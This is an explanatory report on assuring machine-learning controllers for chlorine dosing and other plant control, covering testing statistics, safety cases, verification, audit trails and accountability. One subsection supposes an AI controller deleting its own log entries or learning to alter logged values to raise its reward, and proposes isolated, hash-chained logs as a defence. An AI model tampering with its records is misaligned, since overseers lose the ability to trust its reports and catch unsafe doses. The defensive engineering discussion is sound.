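According to Ladkin and Littlewood, the rule of three is valid only if every failure is detected and the inputs in future use follow the same distribution as the inputs in the test. They insist that a "similar" distribution is not good enough. They describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

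Online learning breaks the assumption that the program stays the same, because each update produces a different controller. Strictly, the count of operating hours then restarts at zero. Retraining a frozen model has the same effect, but less often. A utility that had to retrain every three months would get about 2,190 hours on each version at one plant. Even if it saw no dangerous errors in that time, it could rule out only rates above one in 730 hours, or about one a month. The car-parts factories retrain so often that much of their incident-free record comes from versions they no longer use.

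Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so they could not say how much of the old evidence should carry over after a small change. They also warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failure gives confidence that it hasn't. This is more troubling for a learned controller because retraining can change every weight in a network, whereas a programmer may repair ordinary code by changing a few lines.

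Even if the program stays the same, the plant can drift, which weakens earlier test evidence much as a change to the program would. A clean record from last year shows only how the controller performed with the river conditions and sensors it had then.

Many hours of testing may include few hours of rare, difficult conditions. A hundred plants could collect 30,000 hours in 12.5 days of July, with no snowmelt. One plant would need 3.4 years, which would include three or four springs. If snowmelt takes up 5% of that time, the record contains only 1,500 hours of it, enough to rule out error rates above one in 500 snowmelt hours. Plants on the same river add less evidence than their number suggests, because one storm tests them all in the same way.

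The assumption that every failure is detected is perhaps the easiest to overlook. If an analyser sticks at a normal reading, the log records hours of underdosing as successes.

### Moving trust to something simpler

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers can certify airliners without 342,000 years of testing because they also understand the design. Engineers examine how the system works and how its makers built it until they are confident that it contains few faults or none. If they are 95% sure that it has no faults, *n* hours of testing without a failure lets them predict about 10*n* more failure-free hours. Testing alone gives only an even chance of another *n* hours without a failure.

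Learned systems don't qualify for this bonus. Developers arrive at these systems' behaviour by experiment, using a limited set of examples, and nobody understands their inner workings well enough to be confident that no faults remain. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers should trust the learned part as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards, the last of which engineers can build and check by conventional means. They call this the dependability perspective. The alternative, the trustworthiness perspective, is to gain confidence in the learned part itself through careful training, testing and internal limits.

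They don't think either is enough everywhere. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which generally takes machine learning, so the guard has the same problem it was meant to solve. The advice is easier to follow in waterworks, where a float switch can detect a full tank and an analyser can measure chlorine without machine learning.

A second learned controller would be a poor safeguard against the first one's failures, because the two may fail together. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Testing is also a poor way to detect this dependence. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and fail together once in 10 million hours. Independent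 programs would fail together about 1,000 times less often. But a tester could watch these two for a century without seeing a joint failure, and wrongly conclude that they were independent.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), by the same two engineers, shows a weakness in the argument. It says that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check software against its specification, and traces the accidents to faulty requirements, as with the 737 MAX. A simple guard can also have faulty requirements, such as a limit set too low for cold water, though its simplicity leaves engineers more time to get them right.

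### Building a safety case

People who want to trust the learned part more can reply that they have other evidence besides hours of running. A safety case brings that evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for building one around a trained model, called AMLAS, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate with a program that recognises stop signs. For chlorine dosing, its six stages might go like this:

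1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the plant and its hazards, and decide which safety requirements fall on the controller.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into targets that a model can meet or miss, including how well it must perform and over what range of temperature, flow and cloudiness.
3. **Data.** They specify data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A separate team collects the final test data and keeps them from the developers.
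4. **Learning.** The developers train several candidates, record the reasons for their choices and select one using their own tests.
5. **Verification.** The separate team looks for realistic cases that might defeat the model, and adds mathematical proofs where it can.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers check that the model still performs on the plant's own hardware, then monitor whether their assumptions continue to hold.

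A failure at any stage sends the team back to an earlier one. Much of this overlaps with the draft medicines rules, but AMLAS also requires each stage to produce part of a written argument. If nobody has snowmelt data, the gap appears in the argument as an unsupported claim.

Paterson and colleagues designed the method mainly for models that learn offline from labelled examples. A reinforcement-learning policy has no fixed set of examples, because its actions determine the data it receives next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the three data sets with plans for training, internal testing and independent verification.

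They tried the adapted method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal on at least 60% of trips, hit an obstacle on no more than 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 random trials, it reached the goal 60.2% of the time, collided on 7.6% of trips and averaged 15.9 steps in unsafe zones, so the developers passed the design. The verification team ran 500 more random trials with similar results, then 250 that began close to the obstacle. In those 250, the vehicle reached the goal 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.5 steps in unsafe zones. Both results missed the requirements, so the team sent the design back.

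The example is a good argument for targeted tests by people who didn't build the controller. It also shows how easily passing a test can make a controller look better than it is. With 1,000 trials, a result of 60.2% is compatible with a true rate of 58%, which would fail. The limit of 20 steps applied to each trip, but the researchers compared it with the average. Many trips could have exceeded the limit even though the average was 15.9. A water utility would make the same mistake if it compared its average chlorine level with a minimum that every reading must meet.

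The National Academies report recommends steps similar to AMLAS's third and fifth stages. Its committee wants engineers to divide the operating domain into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each, because training that minimises average error tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. The committee found that this is partly why current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. It also found that some assumptions behind a validation, such as whether known unusual cases resemble future ones, "cannot be checked prior to deployment". The report relies heavily on examples from computer vision, where errors are frequent. Readings from a chlorine analyser are easier to interpret than camera images taken in fog, but the finding about rare cases applies to both.

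One of the committee's remedies for systems that meet new situations is an "outer loop", in which engineers collect the novel cases and retrain the model. Retraining should make the controller better, but each round also restarts the count of failure-free hours used in the rule of three. A utility can ease this conflict by retraining only when monitoring shows a need, and by keeping every past failure and difficult case as a test for the next version.

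### Proving what a network will do

A test covers one input at a time, while a mathematical proof can cover a whole range. Take a toy network with a single neuron, which sets a chlorine dose from the water temperature *T*:

dose = 1 + 0.4 × max(0, 3 − 0.5*T*)

For any temperature from 0 to 10 degrees, the term 3 − 0.5*T* lies between −2 and 3. The neuron turns negative values into zero, so its output lies between 0 and 3, and the dose lies between 1 and 2.2 milligrams per litre. This proof covers every temperature in the range, so values such as 4.37 degrees don't need separate tests.

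In a real network, the ranges from many neurons combine, and the calculated limits become too loose to be useful. Verification software then splits the problem into cases by whether each neuron is on or off. Ten undecided neurons can give 1,024 cases, and 300 can give more cases than there are atoms in the observable universe. The software avoids checking most of them individually by ruling out large groups at once, but the work can still grow very quickly.

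In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved properties of 300-neuron networks from an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, for example, that most of the networks would never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within stated distances and speeds. Later tools have handled some networks with millions of weights, but mostly for the narrower question of whether a tiny change to one particular image can alter its label. Paterson and colleagues say that these methods still don't scale to many of the networks industry uses, and the National Academies committee calls the kinds of disturbance the methods cover highly restrictive.

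Plant controllers can be much smaller than image networks. The water-plant model from Drayton Valley has 1,024 neurons in its two main layers, which makes some useful proofs feasible. For each of several thousand recorded conditions, engineers might show that a 2% sensor error could not change the dose by more than 5%. A proof over the full range of all 142 inputs would be far harder, and the computation might never finish.

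Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a complete proof applies only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and reality may differ from that description. The drone networks' proof would still hold if a faulty sensor reported the wrong position for the other aircraft. To prove that chlorine at the outlet stays in range, engineers would also need equations for the pump, the pipes and how the water consumes chlorine, and the proof would be only as reliable as those equations. For a simple maximum dose, capping the network's output is usually easier than proving that the network never exceeds the maximum.

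### Simulators, shadow running and staged release

Butler and Finelli showed that slow systems need far less testing time if a computer can simulate each test faster than real time. For example, a controller that acts every 15 minutes makes 12 billion decisions in 3 billion hours. At a tenth of a second per decision, 1,000 computers could work through them in two weeks. But Butler and Finelli were not very hopeful about this in practice, because slower systems often do more computing per decision and somebody still has to judge whether each answer was right.

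The larger problem is that those two weeks would measure the error rate only in the simulator. If the simulator doesn't model fouled sensors, even a long record without errors is no evidence of how the controller would handle them. If engineers think there is even a 1% chance that they left out an important hazard, that doubt matters more than whether the controller ran for a million simulated hours or a billion. The German heating policy, which lost its cost advantage on the real plant, is a mild example of what the National Academies report calls sim-to-real shift.

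Simulators are much better at finding failures than at ruling them out. If a controller underdoses chlorine in a realistic simulated thaw, engineers learn that it needs more work without exposing customers to undertreated water. They can also test the simulator by running it with the doses the plant used during last spring's thaw and comparing the simulated chlorine levels with the recorded ones.

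Running the controller in shadow mode tests it on real inputs instead of simulated ones. It receives live readings and proposes doses while the old controls run the plant. Staff can see how it handles missing data, how often its proposals would have hit a limit, and where they differ from what the existing controls do. A year of this would cover every season at almost no risk.

But a shadow controller's decisions are never carried out. Suppose water takes 30 minutes to reach the analyser and the controller acts every 15. If it were running the plant, it might raise the chlorine dose, detect no change, raise it again and end up with far too much. In shadow, the extra chlorine is never added, so the overshoot never appears. The National Academies committee warns that learned controllers can be unstable in this way, and shadow running reveals almost none of this instability. The hours in shadow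 are therefore evidence about the controller's individual proposals, not about how it would perform when running the plant.

Eventually the controller has to run the plant, and staged release limits the harm it can do while evidence builds up. It might start at one site, during the day, with staff present and a narrow range of doses. Bloomfield and Rushby call a formal version of this bootstrapping. The evidence at launch has to cover only the first period of operation, rather than the system's whole life. If the fleet will run for a combined 100,000 hours in its first year, engineers who already have strong confidence in the design may need only 10,000 hours of testing before launch. Experience from the first year then supports operation in the second.

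A learned controller without that prior confidence does not get the tenfold bonus. By Littlewood and Strigini's calculation, it would have to run for 100,000 hours without failure to have an even chance of running another 100,000 without failure. The safety researcher Philip Koopman also objects that early users carry more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this but think the unequal risk is ethical if it is tolerable from the start. Residents of the first town to use a dosing controller would not have volunteered, so the separate protection has to make the risk tolerable in the first stage without relying on the controller's record.

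Each stage should also last long enough to include the conditions in which the controller is most likely to fail, such as thaws and storms. If Guelph's 35 facilities were similar enough, they could collect three plant-years in about a month. But if that month had no thaw or storm, the utility would meet its numerical target without testing the controller in those conditions.

### Results that would change minds

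A process safety engineer should be impressed if 100 similar plants ran the same frozen controller for a full year, through every season, without a single dangerous command. The rule of three would put the rate below one in 33 years at each plant, far below the one a year that the protection was designed to handle. The record would have to include dangerous commands that the guards blocked, as well as incidents that reached customers. It would be more persuasive if the safety case had predicted the result in advance, because both the controller and the validation method would then have passed a test.

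Those who favour validation would have reason to worry if a controller passed independent, targeted tests for snowmelt and then ordered dangerous doses in its first real thaw. They could retrain the controller, but they would also have to explain why their tests missed the problem and why anyone should trust the same tests next time.

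## Do audit trails make anyone answerable?

If a controller passes its tests and later orders a dangerous dose, investigators need a good record of its actions to reconstruct the event. The record can also help a court or regulator decide who was responsible, and it can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt if somebody reads it in time. A record can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. Knight Capital's 97 largely unread e-mails are useful evidence of what went wrong, but they did not protect the firm.

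### Records of what people did

The US Food and Drug Administration's basic rule on electronic records, *Part 11* (eCFR, 1997), requires time-stamped audit trails of "operator entries and actions" that create, change or delete a record. Changes must not hide earlier entries. Companies must also have written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures. The rule exempts records that food factories keep under Part 117, the agency's main hygiene and hazard-control rule for human food.

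European inspectors proposed more detailed requirements in July 2025, alongside their draft on AI. PIC/S's draft *Annex 11*, which covers computer systems in medicines factories, requires the audit trail to record who made a change, when, and the old and new values. The system must also ask the person for a reason. No user may edit the trail. Only an administrator with no part in manufacturing may change its settings, and doing so creates an entry.

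Both rules are mainly about people. The European draft requires an audit trail of "all manual user interactions", so if a technician raised a chlorine setpoint from 1.0 to 1.2, the trail would contain a name and a reason. If a learned controller made the same change, there would be no user to name or question. A utility that copied these rules would have to treat the controller as a user and give it its own account. If the controller shared an account with the operators, nobody could later tell their commands apart.

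PIC/S accepts that reading every entry may be ineffective. It wants reviewers who were not directly involved to concentrate on the riskiest changes, normally before a batch is released. In one version of this, which the industry calls "review by exception", people read only the entries that software has flagged as unusual.

A controller that sets a dose every 15 minutes makes 35,040 decisions a year. If software flagged 1% of them, a reviewer would have about one a day to read, or 34 a day across 35 sites. Reading a random 1% would take the same effort but would probably miss a rare fault. If 20 decisions in the year were bad, the chance of missing all of them would be 82% (0.99²⁰). Flagging works better for faults that engineers have foreseen, so a utility should probably do both.

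The draft is not final. In April, *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reported that the drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments but still had to review them in detail. GMP Publishing's *EMA* gives the end of 2026 as the target date.

### The Flash Crash and the database built after it

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, says nearly $1 trillion of value temporarily disappeared. Some shares traded at $1 and others at more than $100,000. Regulators had to piece together records from many exchanges and brokers, and took almost five months to publish their reconstruction.

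The regulators' report described how a fund company's automated program had sold about $4.1 billion of futures as prices fell. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the same futures market that day. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them. Despite his plea, economists still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. Years before anyone was charged, regulators had a detailed account of the trading.

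In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the consolidated audit trail, a single database of every order, change, cancellation and trade in US-listed shares and options. They finished it in July 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the plan was for 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 the database took in about 611 billion per trading day, or 154 trillion in total. The SEC had expected it to cost $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million.

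The database is designed for investigation after the event. Regulators receive the final version of each order's history five days after the trade, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). To save money, the SEC has agreed to let the operators supply an earlier, provisional version only on request. Regulators can still investigate a fraud after five days, but that delay is far too long for stopping a runaway program like Knight's.

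Some of the changes made to save money and protect privacy make it harder to assign responsibility. In January 2026 the SEC approved removing customers' names, addresses and dates of birth, so regulators have to get identities from other sources. Better Markets also objects to deleting data after three years, when the time limit for bringing a securities fraud case is generally five. The group advocates for the database, but this criticism is fair. It also points out that SEC staff used the database to uncover a scheme that had made at least $47 million in illegal profits. *The CAT's Ninth Life*, from the law firm Katten, notes that the SEC is now asking whether to eliminate the database.

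### Flight recorders and investigation without blame

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. The data recorder keeps at least 25 hours of readings, and US rules require it to record at least 88 kinds of data on airliners built since August 2002. Investigators recovered the recorders of Air France flight 447 from the Atlantic seabed nearly two years after the crash. Until then, they knew from automatic messages that the speed readings had disagreed, but not how the crew had responded.

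Under international aviation rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, and in the United States their final reports cannot be used in lawsuits for damages. People have more reason to be frank when their answers are less likely to be used against them. Prosecutors and courts can still hold a separate inquiry to decide who was responsible.

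Many airlines also routinely analyse flight data for problems such as landings that were too fast. They generally agree with pilots' unions not to use the data for punishment except in serious cases. This analysis is the closest aviation comes to using recorders for early detection, and a utility could copy it cheaply by comparing each week's doses with what simple flow-based dosing would have given.

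Even good recorders have gaps. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recording was lost because the recorder kept only two hours of sound and nobody stopped it in time. Investigators also found that Boeing had no record of its staff removing the panel and refitting it without the bolts. They could establish what had gone wrong with the aircraft, but not who had done the work.

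### What a log must hold to replay a decision

Engineers replay a decision by running the same model on the same inputs and checking whether it gives the same command. A plant's ordinary data archive is seldom enough for this, because many archives save space by storing a reading only when it has changed by more than a set amount. The stored value may therefore differ slightly from the one the model received.

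| What to record | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| The exact inputs the model received | The plant's archive may have rounded or dropped them |
| The model version, with a stored copy | Engineers may have retrained the model since |
| Anything the model carried over from earlier decisions, and any random numbers it used | The same inputs could otherwise give a different command |
| The command proposed, the command sent and the equipment's response | A guard may have changed the command, or a valve may have stuck |
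| The limits in force | Somebody may have altered them since |
| Each override, with the person or device and the reason | Otherwise the controller may get the blame or credit for someone else's decision |
| The time, from a clock shared by all the equipment | Events may otherwise appear in the wrong order |

An audit trail can record events in the wrong order if its clocks disagree, a problem that is easy to overlook. Suppose the controller's clock runs three minutes ahead of the operator's console. If the controller raises a dose and the operator correctly cuts it two minutes later, the log will list the operator's action first, and the controller will seem to have undone a sound decision. European rules require high-frequency traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time, but a waterworks could manage with about a second.

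Storage is not much of an obstacle. The 480 sensor channels at the Drayton Valley treatment plant produce about 41 million readings a day. At 16 bytes per timestamped value, they take up 0.66 gigabytes a day, or about 240 gigabytes a year before compression. An ordinary hard drive could hold many years of readings. Recording 96 decisions a day at 2 kilobytes each adds only 70 megabytes a year, and a copy of a network with 300,000 weights takes little more than a megabyte.

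Decisions made by language-model agents are harder to replay. The log would have to include the full text the model received, including any description of the plant, such as the 45,000 characters that Joo and Kim supplied. If the utility rents the model and the supplier withdraws that version, nobody can replay the decision. The utility should either get a contractual right to the old version or avoid using such a model for decisions the utility may later have to explain.

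### What happened, and why

A successful replay proves that the model produces that command from those inputs. It doesn't show why, because engineers cannot trace a neural network's output back to a rule that somebody wrote.

Engineers can learn more by changing one input at a time, for instance to check whether the dose depends more on the date than on the temperature. But this test can mislead if cold water and winter dates nearly always occurred together in the training data. The model will have hardly seen cold water in April, so its response to that combination may be a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary weather.

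Responsibility usually depends on earlier decisions, made when people chose training data with few cold springs, wrote the reward and accepted the test results. A log of doses doesn't record those decisions, so investigators would need the development records that the draft medicines rules and a safety case call for, linked to the model version in the log.

### Keeping the controller away from its own log

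A controller that can write to its log could damage it by accident. A language-model agent with access to files might delete old entries to free up space. If a learning controller's reward depended on logged values, it could learn by trial and error to alter them, because that would raise its score without improving the water. The log should therefore sit on a separate machine that takes readings directly from the instruments and equipment over a one-way data connection.

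Engineers can also make tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Each entry stores a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the fingerprint before it:

fingerprint*ₙ* = H(entry*ₙ*, fingerprint*ₙ*₋₁)

If somebody alters entry 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any after it. A person with full access could recalculate all of those fingerprints, so the utility should send the latest one to an outsider, such as its regulator, every day. The chain protects entries only after they are made, so it would also preserve false readings from a stuck analyser.

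### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include who checked each match. The provider of a pump controller has to work out what to record.

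Providers and the organisations using their systems must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Six months is short for a waterworks, because a utility that kept logs only that long and noticed a problem during this year's snowmelt would have no log of last year's to compare it with. At 240 gigabytes a year, ten years of logs would take up 2.4 terabytes, which the utility could afford to store.

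The act also requires providers to report serious incidents, within two days if they seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That rule is worth copying even where the act doesn't apply, because an engineer may first react to a bad dose by retraining the model, which could obscure the cause. These requirements, like the duty to provide human oversight, do not yet apply to infrastructure.

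### When a court trusts the wrong record

Between 1999 and 2015, the Post Office and other British authorities prosecuted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, mostly for theft, fraud or false accounting. The evidence often came from Horizon, a Fujitsu-supplied accounting system that showed money missing from their branches. Some of those prosecuted went to prison, and many others paid the supposed shortfalls out of their savings.

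English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. A defendant who disputes the record therefore has to find evidence of a fault. The people running Post Office branches had no access to the system's internal records, and in many cases the Post Office neither obtained nor disclosed the full data.

In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely without the person running the branch knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed hundreds more.

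Horizon produced an audit trail, which made the prosecutions look stronger. The same could happen at a waterworks if the log showed that an operator had "accepted" a dose, but the screen had frozen and the system had recorded acceptance by default. An operator facing blame should have access to the whole log and an expert to read it. The utility, which controls the system, should have to show that the record was reliable.

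### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers by shifting blame to the nearest operator.

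On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's detailed records showed that its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving. It had also programmed a one-second delay before hard braking, to reduce false alarms, and had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier.

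The remaining safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but they also criticised Uber's poor safety planning and supervision. Uber filmed its drivers, but managers rarely looked at the recordings, which could have shown them that some drivers were not watching the road. A prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

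Elish's term fits only partly. Vasquez could have braked if she had been watching, and it was her job to watch. But the decisions to remove the second crew member and switch off the emergency braking also contributed to the death, and no court convicted the people who made them. The log allowed the crash to be reconstructed to a fraction of a second, but it did not make the company criminally answerable.

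An on-call operator responsible for 35 learned controllers would be exposed to blame in the same way. The log would show an alarm at 2:10 and no response until 2:40. It might not show that 34 other alarms had come in at the same time, or that a manager had decided to have only one person on call. A fair log would include the operator's whole workload, and the utility would keep a record of the staffing decision with the log.

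### People who are answerable in advance

Medicines law assigns responsibility to a specific person before anything goes wrong. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a Qualified Person certifies each batch. That person must know the relevant manufacturing steps in detail, and must personally ensure that the company's licence permits the certification and that the certification is recorded in a register, which must remain available for at least five years.

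Nobody could personally check everything behind a batch. The European Commission lists 21 further points that the Qualified Person may delegate, including whether the records are complete and whether the processes are still in their validated state. The Qualified Person remains responsible for ensuring that others have done this work, and needs continuing assurance that relying on them is justified. The role will continue under the EU's new medicines legislation, which enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026).

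Unlike Vasquez, a Qualified Person can take time over the decision, consult the records and refuse. A utility could not have somebody certify each dose, but a named engineer could certify each model version for a fixed period, such as three months. The certificate would cover the test results, the limits, the fallback and the staffing. If the engineer refused to sign, the plant would run on its conventional controls.

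Britain applies a similar idea to managers. Since 2016, the senior managers regime has required the most senior people in a bank to have regulators' approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulators have to prove the failure, because the government dropped a plan to make managers prove their innocence.

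In April 2023 regulators fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators found that Abarca had relied on a supplier's assurances about its readiness without making sure the bank had examined them properly. A manager who relied on a supplier's test report when buying a learned controller could make the same mistake.

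Such fines have been rare, so it is hard to know how much the regime changes behaviour. But it does put responsibility on someone with the money and authority to fix a problem, which a night operator usually lacks. That person may also need reviewers who can effectively challenge the model, since a manager who can't judge it has to rely mostly on the supplier's word.

### An investigation with a known answer

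Utilities could test how well their logs support an investigation by staging an incident. One team would introduce a fault on a simulator connected to the real logging equipment and record what it did. A second team, given only the logs and the development records, would have to reproduce the controller's command, find the cause, and determine who could have prevented the harm and whether they had enough information and time to do so. In some trials, the first team would also alter a log entry or freeze a sensor's reading to see whether the second team noticed.

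If investigators usually reproduced the command but blamed the wrong cause, the logs would be good enough for reconstructing commands but unsafe to use as evidence against a person. If they could have found the fault in entries made weeks earlier, the utility would need to improve its routine log reviews rather than collect more data.

Only real incidents can show whether anyone is answerable. For each one, a regulator could publish who set the limits, approved the model and decided the staffing, and who was penalised. If, after a dozen incidents, the penalties had fallen almost entirely on operators while the causes lay mostly in other people's decisions, the logs would be helping to create moral crumple zones. If managers and suppliers had also faced consequences where the evidence implicated them, the case for relying on audit trails where nobody can approve each decision would be much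 stronger.

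## Water: what would fit treatment works and supply networks

Some waterworks already have learned controllers whose decisions investigators might have to reconstruct. Most published results describe savings, and the simulations cover hazards that the savings figures leave out.

### Where learned control stands

K-water, South Korea's state-owned water company, has gone furthest in using AI to run treatment plants. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) reports that the company has put AI into 43 large plants, where the software controls eight processes, from river intake to disinfection. Models trained on one to three years of data make new predictions every one to five minutes, and the software then sets valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules. For chemical dosing, it first sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, with separate models for conditions such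 as heavy rain and excessive algae.

K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes treatment processes that run autonomously and an energy system that only suggests operating plans. The Asian waterworks training network A1-HRD (2025) visited the Hwaseong plant, which can treat 260,000 cubic metres a day. It found 25 employees working shifts in teams of four, with little human involvement in setting chemical doses. Neither Shin nor A1-HRD explains when those employees may override the software, or how often they do.

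K-water puts the savings at more than 4% on chemicals and 5% on electricity. Shin's figures imply total savings of roughly $6.7 million a year, nearly half of it from cheaper equipment inspections, for a project that cost $34.6 million. A count of dangerous commands would be better evidence of safety than these savings. If all 43 plants ran the same unchanged software for a year without a dangerous command, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about one such command every 14 years at each plant.

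Savings are not guaranteed either. 김 (2026) reports in *600억 스마트 하수처리장, 성능기준 없었다…5곳은 전기·약품 더 써* that the South Korean government spent more than 60 billion won on smart sewage works without setting performance criteria, and that five of the 17 sites used more electricity or chemicals during the project.

In North America, the published research supports prediction better than control. Besides the membrane-pressure study by Coblin and colleagues, *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) tested predictions at a working drinking-water plant. Its models estimated a sum of future sensor readings, giving the nearest ones the most weight, and those that kept learning in service did better than those frozen after training. RLCore now sells a continually learning product that works alongside a plant's existing controls. The company's sales claim, reported in Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*, is that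 the product cuts chemical and energy use by 15% to 25%. Its continual learning would also keep restarting the count of failure-free hours.

### Advice, setpoints and direct dosing

A wrong recommendation has no effect until somebody acts on it. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) used four years of a utility's data to recommend pump and valve settings for the next 24 hours. An operator could properly review one plan a day, but hardly a new dose every five minutes.

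If a learned controller changes the chlorine setpoint, the conventional loop below it still adjusts for flow. If it sets the injection rate directly, that protection is lost. Suppose a model sets the rate at 35 milligrams of chlorine a second for a flow of 35 litres a second, and the flow then halves. Until the next command, the water gets twice the intended dose. Engineers can avoid this by having the model choose the dose in milligrams per litre and the PLC multiply it by the flow.

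Chlorination is harder across a whole network because chlorine decays on the way to customers. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (Monsia, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks evolved to run five injection stations in a simulated network, using chlorine readings from 17 points and flow readings from two pipes. A faster neural network replaced the full simulator during training. The evolved controllers outperformed a standard reinforcement-learning method.

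Their training rewarded low chlorine use, even concentrations, smooth changes and staying within chlorine limits. It left out infection risk, which the researchers assessed only afterwards, because contamination struck at random and they could not calculate the risk reliably at each step. A utility should be wary of a controller rewarded for using less chlorine but never directly penalised for making people ill. The simulation also allowed injections of zero to 10,000 milligrams per litre, so a real network would need a separate limit to block most of that range.

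### Underdosing

Under the federal rule at 40 CFR 141.72, chlorine in the water leaving a US plant that draws on a river or lake may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. The four hours are a legal tolerance, and nearby customers could drink the under-chlorinated water much sooner. In four hours, a well the size of Guelph's would deliver about 500,000 litres, and a controller acting every five minutes would issue 48 commands.

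The limit is also too low to use alone, because the Oregon utility's chlorine level was nearly nine times as high and still inadequate in cold weather. An automatic shutdown also needs the continuously recalculated minimum described earlier.

The plant reaches a safe state by stopping the affected source and supplying customers from storage, or by starting a standby pump at a fixed dose. If neither works, an operator can set a dosing pump by hand and check the water with a portable test kit. Staff have as long to respond as the water takes to get from the analyser to the first customer, plus any time they can gain by isolating storage.

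Federal rules also cover a failed analyser. A plant using surface water may switch to hand samples every four hours for up to five working days (40 CFR 141.74). Larger groundwater systems that must monitor chlorine continuously have 14 days to restore the equipment (40 CFR 141.403). Hand samples are a reasonable check on a fixed dose, but a controller acting every 15 minutes would make 16 decisions between samples. The utility should therefore switch the controller off as soon as the analyser fails.

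Surface-water systems serving 3,300 people or fewer may rely on one to four hand samples a day all year round. They should not let a learned controller set the chlorine dose until they install a continuous analyser.

### Overdosing

The federal maximum for chlorine, 4 milligrams per litre, applies to a yearly average. A system that averaged 1 milligram per litre for eleven months and 30 for the twelfth would still comply, because its yearly average would be about 3.4. Engineers therefore have to choose their own limit for the concentration at any moment and build it into the separate trip described earlier in the dosing calculation.

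In February 2021, somebody raised the sodium hydroxide setpoint at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change on screen and reversed it. The county sheriff said the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach customers, and other checks would have caught the problem first. The sheriff blamed a hacker, but the FBI later could not confirm an intrusion. Whatever the cause, a control system that accepts a setpoint 111 times the normal one would also accept it from a learned controller.

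Stopping the dosing pump prevents more chemical from entering the water but does not correct water already dosed. The plant also has to close its outlet or divert that water, then flush it away. Staff can restart the pump at a fixed dose once a hand sample confirms that the chemical level is safe.

### Pressure loss and overflow

Pressure can fall within seconds of a pump stopping, although a raised storage tank may sustain it for hours. Many US states require at least 20 pounds per square inch throughout the network, enough to push water about 14 metres up a pipe. The safe state is therefore to keep pumping, either under a conventional pressure loop or at a constant speed with the tank supplying the difference. If those fail, staff can start each pump at its own panel or open a connection to a neighbouring system. After a serious loss of pressure, the utility may have to tell people to boil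 their water.

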